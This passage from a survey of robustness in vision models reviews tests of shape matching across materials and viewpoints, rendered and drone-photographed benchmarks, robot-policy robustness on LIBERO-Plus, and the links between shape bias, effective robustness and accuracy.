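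Paired pictures like those Dünkel and colleagues made for weather and style would be a better control, although the generator could still change the object's shape.

Unfamiliarity with generated pictures also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues further trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus 111,098 extra pictures. When the extra pictures were ImageNet photographs, the network scored 10.4% on ImageNet-D. When they were generated pictures that the selecting models had classified correctly, it scored 27.9%, so it improved without training on the hard pictures. It may have learned what the generator's pictures look like, or what the objects look like in unusual settings. On ObjectNet's real photographs, training with the generated pictures raised the score only 1.3 points above training with the extra photographs, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to generated pictures.

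### Matching one shape in two materials

A program can put a new material on a 3D model without changing its shape. *Do large language vision models understand 3D shapes?* (Eppel, 2024) uses this method to test VLMs. The pictures combine objects from a large public collection, 60,000 materials, and 600 panoramic photographs that supply the background and lighting. Each material is a computer description of how a surface interacts with light, so a new material can change an object's gloss as well as its colour and pattern.

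Each question is an image with four panels. Panel A shows an object, one of the other three shows the same object with something changed, and the remaining two show different objects. The VLM has to say which panel contains the same 3D shape as panel A, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy. Eppel used 1,000 images for each condition. All the objects appear at about the same size.

| What differs between the two pictures of the object | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B | People |
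|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 98% | 82% | 100% |
| Surroundings and lighting | 98% | 98% | 97% | 72% | 100% |
| Material | 96% | 93% | 88% | 56% | 98% |
| Orientation (each object keeps its own surface) | 97% | 99% | 93% | 65% | 100% |
| Orientation (all objects have the same material) | 89% | 87% | 82% | 51% | 98% |
| Orientation and material | 85% | 83% | 74% | 45% | 98% |
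| Orientation, material and surroundings | 82% | 81% | 69% | 44% | 97% |

People were nearly perfect in every condition, and Eppel attributes their few errors to dark or badly rendered pictures. The new materials therefore rarely hid the shape. Llama's low scores are harder to interpret. It failed on 18% of questions even when the two pictures were identical, so it must have had trouble with the four-panel task itself.

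Changing only the material lowered the other three models' scores by 4 to 10 points. This is the cleanest measurement of the effect of material, but the task is easy because the object has the same orientation and outline in both pictures. A model could match the outlines without working out the 3D shape.

Eppel concludes that the models perform well if either the material or the orientation stays the same, and that accuracy drops dramatically when both change. The two orientation conditions suggest, however, that more of the drop came from losing a helpful cue than from the change of material. When each object kept its own surface, a model could find the right panel by colour or pattern. When all the objects had the same material, surfaces no longer helped, and accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Giving every object a different material made the surfaces potentially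 misleading, but lowered accuracy by only another 4 to 8 points.

The changes in orientation and material also don't seem to make each other harder to handle. GPT-4o was right on 89% of questions when only orientation changed and all the objects had the same material, and on 96% when only material changed. Multiplying these gives 85%, the same as its score when both changed. The same calculation predicts 81% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each within 2 points of the measured score. Abbas and Deny found the same pattern for rotation and size.

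For all three models, orientation caused more errors than material. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) suggests that training can largely overcome this weakness. The study tested how well more than 300 people and VGGT, a network trained on several views of each scene, could tell 3D shapes apart, and found no significant difference in accuracy. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), VGGT's image encoder, DINOv2, scored only 28.5 on its own. The study tested 3D shape perception in general, so it does not show whether VGGT would also handle new materials.

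The wording of the prompt affected accuracy about as much as the material did. Accuracy varied by up to 8% between prompts, and a short question worked better than a detailed one with a warning about changes in orientation and texture. Eppel reports results for the best prompts, so the reported accuracy is probably slightly higher than it would be with a prompt chosen in advance.

### LAS&T and its photographs of coated objects

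Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, included this test in a larger collection, the Large Shape and Textures dataset (LAS&T). They added newer models and a check with real objects. To vary an object's material, they covered it with glue and a powder such as sand, spice or coal, painted it, or wrapped it in paper. They also cast some shapes in different materials. The objects included manufactured items, rocks and abstract clay shapes. The team took 130 photographs of them from different angles, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night.

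The researchers also tested image encoders without a language model. They compared the pictures' features directly and chose the panel whose features were most similar to panel A's. In a second version, they first passed the features through a small network trained to extract information about shape. DINOv2 is an encoder trained on images without labels or captions.

| Observer | Material | Orientation and material | All three, rendered | All three, photographs |
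|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| Grok 2 | 95% | 89% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 93% | 79% | 75% | 70% |
| CLIP, direct comparison | 91% | 67% | 55% | 78% |
| CLIP, with extraction network | 90% | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| DINOv2, direct comparison | 96% | 83% | 73% | 90% |
| DINOv2, with extraction network | 96% | 82% | 83% | 86% |
| Network trained only for this task | 98% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
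| People | 98% | 98% | 97% | 100% |

"All three" means orientation, material and surroundings. The VLMs' scores on the photographs were within 7 points of their scores on the renderings, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so artificial-looking pictures are not the main cause of the errors on renderings. With only 130 photographs, small differences mean little. Every photograph combines several changes, so these scores do not isolate the effect of material. A layer of sand also hides fine details and slightly changes an object's shape, though people still matched every object correctly.

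When everything changed, CLIP's original features led to the correct panel in 55% of the renderings, and the extraction network raised this to 80%. The original features evidently contain a good deal of shape information, but it doesn't get much weight in the comparison, which material and surroundings also influence. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained CNNs extract more shape information than they use.

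The network trained only for this task, a CNN, reached 97%, so the pictures contain enough information for an artificial network to learn the task. It was trained to give similar features to pictures of the same shape and different features to pictures of different shapes. Eppel and colleagues conclude that the VLMs' difficulty comes from their training rather than from the task. The comparison supports this, but it is between a specialized network and general models that had no such training.

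o4-mini was the most accurate VLM, 9 points below people on the renderings in which everything changed. It dates from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed that gap.

### Shape or the name of the object?

A VLM can pass many of these tests without comparing shapes in detail. If panel A shows a wooden chair, panel B a furry chair and the other panels a fish and a lamp, the model only has to recognise which objects are chairs. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model understands 3D shape. This is not a weakness when testing object recognition, because a classifier should name an object correctly whatever its material.

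LAS&T's two-dimensional tests help separate the two abilities. Some shapes are outlines of recognisable things such as cars and cats. Others are irregular patches that a program cut out of photographs, most with no obvious name. When the researchers rotated the shapes and covered both shape and background with random textures, o4-mini matched 92% of the recognisable shapes and 83% of the irregular ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 77% and 58%, while people matched all the shapes of both kinds.

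For the irregular shapes, replacing textures with plain colours raised o4-mini's accuracy from 83% to 96% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 58% to 90%. Part of this effect comes from the background, since a textured shape is harder to separate from a textured background than a red shape is from a blue one.

In another experiment, the VLM described the shape in each panel separately, and a second model chose the matching panel from the descriptions alone. For most kinds of shape, this worked almost as well as showing the VLM the panels. Eppel and colleagues infer that VLMs retain little information about a shape beyond what they can put into words. However, on the irregular textured shapes, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68% with the descriptions and 58% with the panels, so it must have extracted some useful information that it did not use when comparing the panels directly.

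### Real objects in different materials

Robots may have to recognise tools made of unusual materials. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) used a camera on a robot arm to photograph ten ordinary tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above. Eight VLMs described each one. Their descriptions were less similar to those written by people for the plastic objects than for the ordinary tools, as measured by CIDEr, which compares wording. The average score of the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, fell from 1.43 to 0.60. One VLM described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling.

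The two sets contain different objects, though. Six of the ten plastic ones are nuts or bolts, and none of the ordinary tools are. A small nut seen from above may be hard to identify in any material. The scores also varied greatly between objects, with a standard deviation of 1.83 for Qwen2.5-VL on the ordinary tools. With ten objects in each set, the model's drop of 0.83 is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. All eight VLMs had lower CIDEr scores on the plastic objects, but four of them scored higher on those objects by another measure of shared wording. The result is too uncertain to show that plastic caused the errors.

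*VLMaterial* (2026) includes a small test with more balanced materials and newer models. It used 41 everyday objects, apparently one for each combination of seven categories and six materials except a paper kettle, which it left out because paper kettles are rare. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL named the category of every object correctly, so their true error rates on similar objects are probably below about 7%. The test found no evidence that these models depend on an object's usual material to name it when materials vary in ordinary ways. However, it used familiar objects in a laboratory and does not cover combinations as odd as a spoon made of fur.

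They were much worse at naming the materials, with 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, 73% for GPT-5 and 68% for Qwen3-VL. They could therefore recognise an object without correctly identifying its material.

*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tests how well observers match materials when the shape or lighting changes. Its rendered images show 135 materials on ten shapes under six kinds of lighting. In the simplest task, an observer sees a reference object and chooses which of two others has the same material. The wrong option can differ only slightly in roughness or in how metallic it is, so the test is difficult for people too.

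| Observer | Overall | Lighting changes | Shape changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2% | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the best of 12 open VLMs | 77.0% | 79.9% | 74.1% |

The overall scores are close, but changing the shape caused more errors for the VLM, while changing the lighting caused more for people. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks, one with extra pictures for context and one with a third option. So the best VLM's judgement of a material depends more on the object's shape than a person's does, even though VLMs can usually name the object whatever it is made of.

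## Rendered scenes in which every factor can be set

A game engine is software that draws the world of a video game from 3D models of objects, places and lamps. Researchers can use one to show the same object repeatedly, changing one setting by a known amount while everything else stays the same. Tests of unusual poses change the angle this way, and shape-matching tests change the material. Researchers can also control the surroundings and the light, and can easily cover every combination of settings. ObjectNet's photographers, by comparison, covered only a fraction of the possible combinations in each category.

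### How PUG builds its pictures

*PUG* (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, 2023) presents image collections that researchers at Meta made with the Unreal Engine. They gathered 3D models of objects and places and built a program that renders scenes on request. A short script sets the object, place, size, surface, angle and light, and the program returns a picture about a second later. With 64 graphics processors, they made over 200,000 pictures in about an hour.

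PUG: Animals contains 215,040 pictures, one for each combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera angles. The texture is either the animal's own or one that looks like sky, grass or asphalt. Researchers can train a network on some combinations and test it on the others.

PUG: ImageNet is a test for classifiers that can already recognize ImageNet's categories. It shows 724 objects from 151 categories and changes one factor at a time. Each object appears in 122 pictures, which cover 64 backgrounds, 18 camera angles, 18 object orientations, 9 surfaces, 7 lights and 6 sizes. The object stands on an empty salt flat unless the background or lighting is being tested. The lighting pictures use a scene called "Opera".

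### Which changes lower accuracy most

The table gives top-1 accuracy for seven of the models. "Turned" means rotated about a vertical axis, and "tipped" means rolled sideways.

| Model | ImageNet | Turned | Tipped | Size | Background | Texture | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 35.7% | 29.5% | 27.0% | 13.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 82.3% | 45.1% | 25.6% | 39.7% | 32.8% | 31.1% | 14.1% |
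| ViT-B | 84.3% | 38.0% | 20.5% | 33.0% | 26.6% | 28.5% | 4.1% |
| ViT-L | 85.8% | 52.4% | 28.4% | 46.4% | 34.6% | 42.9% | 8.9% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 83.6% | 56.9% | 34.2% | 52.9% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 47.5% | 28.5% | 43.1% | 30.9% | 35.0% | 6.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 51.8% | 26.4% | 50.6% | 33.0% | 41.1% | 4.3% |

All 11 models in the main comparison did worst on lighting, scoring between 3% and 19%. However, six of the seven lights are strong colours such as pure red or blue, and the lighting test uses a different scene, "Opera", from the other factors. If the objects are hard to recognise in "Opera" even under white light, the scene accounts for part of the drop. Comparing white with coloured light in that scene would show whether it does, but *PUG* reports only the average over all seven lights.

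Among the factors tested on the salt flat, tipping the object sideways gave the lowest accuracy for every model. Turning it about a vertical axis reduced accuracy much less, as Alcorn and colleagues had found. This ranking depends on how far the researchers varied each factor. They scaled objects from 0.5 to 1.6 times normal size, and accuracy would probably have dropped much more if they had shrunk them to a tenth.

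Tilting the camera rotates the object and its surroundings together, while tipping the object leaves its surroundings level. All 11 models scored 1 to 11 points higher with the tilted camera than with the tipped object. As in Abbas and Deny's test, a mismatch between the object and its surroundings may have caused errors, even though the background was almost empty.

The models rank differently here than on ImageNet. Swin-B was the most accurate on every factor except texture, although ViT-L, ViT-B and DINOv2 all beat it on ImageNet. None of the ten measures of robustness had a statistically significant correlation with ImageNet accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.61, and eight were positive. Their p-values correspond to a sample of about nine models, for which only a correlation above roughly 0.67 would be significant. The test therefore shows that ImageNet accuracy is an unreliable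 guide to robustness, but it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Training with some combinations missing

The researchers also trained ResNet-50s on parts of PUG: Animals. Every network classified more than 99% of its training pictures correctly. After training on 50 backgrounds, a network scored 80% on the animals in the other 14. Accuracy was considerably lower with only 30 training backgrounds. Networks trained on medium-sized animals recognised small and large ones well, while those trained only on small animals did worse on bigger ones.

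In another version of the test, 10 or 20 of the animals appeared on every background during training, and the rest appeared on only some. Accuracy fell, even though seeing ten animals in a museum should help a network recognise the other sixty there if it learns animals and backgrounds separately. The network probably learned to treat the museum as evidence for one of those ten animals, because only they had appeared there in training. That evidence was always misleading in the test, which showed only the other sixty.

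The same approach helped with textures. Networks that had seen ten animals with every surface were better at recognising the other animals with surfaces they had not seen on those animals before. Familiarity with the surfaces apparently mattered more than any false association between a surface and the ten animals.

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, examined what a model needs in order to handle unseen combinations. In the simplest case they consider, a picture is the sum of one part that depends on the animal a and another that depends on the background b:

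f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b).

It follows that

f(penguin, desert) = f(penguin, snow) + f(camel, desert) − f(camel, snow).

A model that learns to draw pictures in this way can draw a penguin in a desert after seeing only the three combinations on the right. It can then interpret a new picture by searching for the animal and background that reproduce it. In real pictures, an animal hides part of the background, so the picture is not a simple sum of its parts, but the full theory allows some interaction between them.

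Most vision models turn a picture into a description of what it shows, rather than generating a picture from a description. Brady and colleagues proved that the rule such a model must obey to handle new combinations is much harder to build in than the rule for a generative model, because it depends on what the unseen pictures look like. In their experiments on rendered images, the non-generative models often failed on new combinations when trained from scratch and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. The generative models improved without extra data.

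Large pretrained models seem to separate some factors better than others. The Meta researchers measured how the features of nine models trained on images and text changed when, for example, the background behind a penguin changed from a village square to a restaurant. They then checked whether the features of other animals changed in the same direction. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, the average was 0.78 for backgrounds, 0.15 for textures and 0.06 for sizes. The figure for backgrounds may be high partly because a new background changes much of the picture, whatever the animal.

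### Is the rendering itself a shift?

The main objection to these tests is that rendered pictures differ from the photographs the models were trained on. Swin-B's accuracy was 27 points lower on turned objects than on ImageNet, but some of that gap may come from the rendering or from the different objects and categories. As with edited photographs, a fairer baseline is an unchanged rendering of the same object, which looks just as artificial.

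PUG: ImageNet includes renderings with the default settings, but *PUG* does not report accuracy on them separately. The researchers instead checked whether a ResNet-101 could recognise each category in at least one setting. The network failed completely on only three of the 151 categories, and they inferred that most other errors were probably due to the changed factors. This check is very weak, because locomotives passed it with an accuracy of 0.31%, or one correct picture in 320. A model guessing among 1,000 categories would have a 27% chance of getting at least one of 320 pictures right.

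In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested a ResNet-18 on 3D models of objects from 16 categories. As a baseline, they first showed it each object in an easy pose on a white background. The network recognised the lemon every time and the banana 97% of the time, better than it did on ImageNet photographs of those categories. But it recognised the mug only 13% of the time and the bowl 18%. Low scores for these two in other scenes would therefore reveal little about how those scenes affect recognition.

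They also placed the mug in 408 different surroundings. The network recognized it best in fields, under open skies and in mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where mugs are much more common. If the network relied on the usual background, the results should have been the opposite. Accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges, which suggests that clutter made the mug harder to recognize.

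Leclerc and colleagues tested texture by giving objects the skins of seven animals, such as zebras and crocodiles. They used only pictures that the network had classified correctly with the original surface. The new skins lowered accuracy by 90% to 95%. Selecting pictures this way makes some drop likely, but one this large is unlikely to come from selection alone. The result, obtained without style transfer, supports Geirhos and colleagues' finding that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely heavily on texture.

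A baseline can't remove the whole problem. If a network barely recognises a rendered object, a small change may cause an error that would not have occurred in a photograph, which would have given the network more evidence of what the object is.

Objects can also be cut out of photographs instead of rendered. Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) made *SI-Score* by pasting 614 such objects onto 867 uncluttered backgrounds, producing 611,608 pictures with controlled sizes, positions and rotations. They reported a model's accuracy at each position as a share of its best accuracy at any position, so a general difficulty with pasted objects would largely cancel out.

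Vision transformers kept more of their accuracy on objects near the edges of the image than CNNs with similar ImageNet scores. A CLIP model was slightly less sensitive to position than a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy was over 10 points higher. Some of the loss near the edges is unavoidable, since up to three quarters of an object could lie outside the frame. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced SI-Score, found that models became less sensitive to position, size and rotation as their training sets grew.

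### Controlled photographs from a drone

Researchers can also control the viewpoint when photographing real objects. In *OOWL500*, Leung, Ho and colleagues (2021) programmed a drone to fly around each of 500 objects, such as shoes, bottles and teddy bears. The drone stopped at eight points, 45 degrees apart, and took 30 pictures at each, for a total of 120,000. Green screens surrounded the object, and ceiling lamps lit it evenly.

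The table shows accuracy on 23 categories shared with ImageNet, averaged over AlexNet, VGG and ResNet.

| Observer | ImageNet photographs | OOWL500 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on ImageNet | 79% | 33% |
| Networks trained further on OOWL500 | 44% | 77% |
| Networks trained further on both | 76% | 78% |
| People | 88% | 87% |

People did equally well on both collections, so the drone's pictures contain enough information to identify the objects. The networks' 46-point drop cannot be due to rendering, but it is not all due to viewpoint, because the drone's pictures also have motion blur, lower resolution and varying exposure.

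To separate these effects, Leung and colleagues started with pictures that a network had classified correctly from its best viewing angle for that category. When they replaced a picture with another from the same angle, differing only in the drone's wobble, accuracy was 80% to 90%. Accuracy from the worst angle was more than 50 percentage points lower than from the best. Starting with correctly classified pictures somewhat exaggerates the effect of the wobble, but viewpoint clearly had the larger effect. Networks trained on web photographs are therefore sensitive to viewpoint in real pictures, as they are in rendered ones.

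OOWL500 does not compare renderings with photographs of the same objects. Leclerc and colleagues report that their simulator findings also held in the physical world. Eppel and colleagues found similar shape-matching scores for renderings and photographs, although the objects were different. Rendered tests therefore seem a reasonable guide to which changes lower accuracy, but the exact size of the drop is less certain.

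Leung and colleagues added renderings of 3D models from the ModelNet collection to the ImageNet training photographs of eight shared categories. This did not raise accuracy on OOWL500's drone pictures, whereas adding real pictures from a single angle raised it by at least 20 points. Renderings can still make good tests if models respond to changes in them much as they would to the same changes in photographs.

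### Robot control

Robots that use images to decide how to move can fail at a task when the scene changes. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Researchers often test these models, also called policies, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven factors in these tasks to create 10,030 variations. The policies train on images from the same simulator, so the rendering itself is not a shift, and the original tasks provide a matched baseline.

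The table compares policies tested by Fei and colleagues; by Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026); in *LoopVLA*; and in *HOG-WAM* (2026). Each figure is the share of tasks completed.

| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | π0.5 | Qwen3OFT | FastWAM | HOG-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | 53.0% | 45.6% | 64.6% | 68.7% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 83.1% | 86.1% | 90.9% | 88.4% |
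| Background texture | 91.0% | 93.9% | 77.3% | 90.2% | 67.9% | 65.2% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 53.2% | 69.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Arm's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% | 50.3% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 65.7% | 73.5% | 73.8% | 73.6% |
| All variations | 67.9% | 79.5% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 74.5% | 75.3% |
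| Figures from | Fei and colleagues | Fei and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | *HOG-WAM* | *HOG-WAM* |

On the original tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.6% of the time, and π0.5 and Qwen3OFT about 95%. New camera viewpoints lowered their success rates far more than new lighting or textures. A policy trained with a fixed camera can learn which movement goes with each position in the picture, but those pairings no longer hold when the camera moves. Training on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with new viewpoints from 55.6% to 92.8%, but helped little when the arm started in a new position.

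The factors vary by different amounts, so the table does not show that viewpoint is always harder than texture. Some variations move the camera by up to 75 degrees, while others change only the wallpaper. *RoboSeed* (2026) also notes that the categories differ in difficulty. The policy it tested succeeded on 96.75% of the original tasks and 80.03% of the variations.

Results for the same policy can also differ greatly between studies. In *ΔWAM* (2026), π0.5 scored 85.7% overall, compared with 65.0% in Shen and colleagues' test, presumably because it was trained differently. The new policy in *ΔWAM* scored slightly higher, at 87.8%. It reached 94.1% with new background textures and 96.2% with new starting positions, but remained weak with new viewpoints.

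A policy may also score well by relying on an input that the change doesn't affect. Some robots have a second camera on the wrist, and the viewpoint changes affect only the fixed camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera's image, three policies still succeeded on 43% to 67% of tasks. They also found that policies can cope with reworded instructions by largely ignoring the instructions. When they changed the instruction to name a different object, success fell almost to zero, and the policies often still handled the original object.

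Several policies coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object moved. Fei and colleagues concluded that these policies had memorised where the target usually was. The small network had similarly learned to tell stars from moons by their positions.

OpenVLA-OFT consistently failed more often under two combined changes than it would have if their effects were independent. The tests by Abbas and Deny and by Eppel did not show this consistent pattern.

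*RoboSnap* (2026) tests a real robot under similar changes, made one at a time, such as switching off the room light, covering the table with a cloth or moving the object about 10 centimetres. Its "background" change adds cubes and fruit to the table, which would be a change of object layout in LIBERO-Plus. Scores with the same label in the two tests may therefore measure different things.

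## Whether robustness to one change carries over to others

A classifier that stays accurate when backgrounds are swapped might also stay accurate with unusual viewpoints and unfamiliar materials. If robustness were one general ability, any one of these tests could replace the others. Researchers check this by comparing many models on several tests, or by training a model to handle one change and then measuring its accuracy under others.

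### Effective robustness

Models that do well on ImageNet tend to do well on every other test, so two tests can agree simply because both reflect general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore calculated effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a shifted test minus the accuracy that its ImageNet score predicts:

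ρ = (accuracy on the shifted test) − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

To obtain the function β, the researchers converted the accuracies of 78 standard models to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitted a straight line. These models were trained only on ImageNet, with no special measures for robustness.

Suppose model A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose the shift halves the odds that a standard model is right. A standard model that scores 80% on ImageNet has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. One that scores 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Compared with standard models of the same ImageNet accuracy, model A has an effective robustness of about +8 points and model B about −6, although B is slightly more accurate on the shifted test.

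A method can also raise effective robustness by lowering ordinary accuracy, which is not a useful gain, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a model. On a test that used the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on that test by an average of 8.5 points.

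### Edited pictures and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. They called a shift natural if the test images were unmodified photographs, as in ObjectNet, and synthetic if the images were altered versions of existing pictures, for example with added noise, blur, simulated weather or painted styles.

The standard models lay very close to the fitted line on ObjectNet and on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure. Most models with added robustness methods lay near it too. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to brightness changes and blur was a better predictor than robustness to most other corruptions, but training on these changes did not produce substantial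 effective robustness on the new photographs.

Larger and more varied training sets helped most consistently, though the gains were small and uneven. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the trend. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness, meaning its accuracy under shift was slightly lower than the trend predicted.

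Robustness from some synthetic training did carry over to ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories. Combining two methods that alter training pictures gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points there, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7. These methods may help because they make a network less dependent on fine surface detail, which cartoons lack.

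Some edited tests may still predict performance on photographs, despite the weak correlations. The synthetic shifts in the study were mostly corruptions and attacks, and did not include swapped backgrounds or rendered viewpoints. The models it tested are also old. The best ObjectNet scores have since risen to nearly 90%, and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that models now outperform people on some corruptions.

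### Does a stronger shape bias make networks more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues found that training on Stylized-ImageNet raised both a ResNet-50's shape bias and its accuracy on distorted pictures, and argued that the stronger shape bias caused the higher accuracy. But the network also sees much more varied pictures in stylised training, which could make it more robust whether or not it uses shape.

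Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues separated these explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, using small ResNets trained on 20 ImageNet categories. They used edge drawings, which contain no texture, as well as stylised photographs. All the networks scored about 87% on ordinary pictures, so general accuracy cannot explain the differences between them. The table shows how the networks classified 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy under 15 kinds of corruption.

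| Pictures used besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

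Mummadi and colleagues judged shape bias mainly by the number of shape answers, and concluded that training on edge drawings increased it more than training on stylised photographs. The usual measure, the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, reverses that order because the network trained on stylised photographs rarely gave the texture answer. On either measure, training on edge drawings greatly increased shape bias, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell by almost 3 points. Training on the blended pictures gave the best accuracy, with a fairly low shape bias.

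All four networks trained with stylisation beat the two trained without it. Styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. The researchers concluded that the variety of styles improves robustness and that the stronger shape bias is a by-product.

They also adjusted just the few parameters that rescale and shift features in the network trained only on ordinary photographs, leaving its filters fixed. Doing this on blurred pictures raised accuracy under blur from 43% to 77%. The filters were therefore already extracting features useful under blur, but the network had given them too little weight.

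Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested whether shape bias was related to robustness across 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They kept the architecture fixed because a better one might raise both shape bias and robustness, making the two correlate. Networks with a higher shape bias were generally less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among networks that were not adversarially trained, shape bias correlated significantly only with accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylised pictures, which lack the usual textures. Adversarially trained networks did best on those pictures when their shape bias was around 50%.

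The study also measured how much networks rely on coarse or fine detail and at which levels of detail noise affects them most. None of these tendencies predicted performance on every kind of test. ImageNet accuracy was a better predictor. Its correlation with the other benchmarks averaged 0.79, excluding stylised pictures and adversarial attacks. These are correlations among existing networks, so shape bias could still help when combined with something else.

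The type of corruption also matters. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with more shape bias usually cope better with changes of style and worse with noise. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) found a different division in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, where they replaced half of the training pictures with edge-like versions for one ResNet-50 and with shuffled tiles for another.

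| Corruption | Trained with edges | Trained with shuffled tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| Frost | 46.4% | 33.9% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Average of 15 | 45.6% | 41.3% |

The shape-trained network did better on average, but the other network did better on elastic distortion and all four kinds of blur. Qiu and colleagues say this is because blur damages shape more than texture, but Jiang and colleagues used blur specifically to suppress texture. The tiles also complicate the comparison, because the largest were a quarter of the picture's width and would have contained recognisable parts.

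The category of object made a difference too. The researchers trained networks on shape or texture alone and tested them on corrupted pictures. On man-made objects, the networks trained on shape were 34% accurate and those trained on texture were 19% accurate. On animals, the networks trained on texture did slightly better, at 28% against 25%. A test set with many animals could therefore favour a different network than a test set of furniture and tools would.

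*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that pretraining on object shapes raised both shape bias and average accuracy across 17 sets of altered pictures. Like stylised training, this pretraining changed more than the network's preference for shape, so the two gains may have separate causes.

Robustness may also be related to a more direct measure of shape recognition. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi and colleagues compared 86 models on an anagram test, in which the same patches are arranged to form two different objects. Models with higher anagram scores also tended to favour the object over the background and to be more robust to noise. Anagram scores correlated only moderately with shape bias (0.64). They also measure more than general accuracy, since a SigLIP ViT-B/16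 recognised both objects in 78% of the pairs and a ViT-B/16 trained on category labels in 24%, although both scored about 75% on ImageNet.

These results suggest that one ability can affect performance on several tests. However, the highest anagram scores came from models such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. That training may have improved all three results independently. Repeating the comparison with one architecture and one training set, as Gavrikov and Keuper did for shape bias, would help rule this out.

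### Viewpoint training on other tests

Ruan and colleagues also tested their viewpoint-trained ResNet-50 on other collections, alongside an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on renderings from random angles.

| Test | Ordinary training | Random angles added | Worst angles added | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 28.2% | 32.8% | 39.0% | 10.8 points |
| MIRO | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.9% | 8.5 points |
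| ObjectNet | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% | 1.5 points |
| ImageNet-R | 45.1% | 45.1% | 46.5% | 1.4 points |
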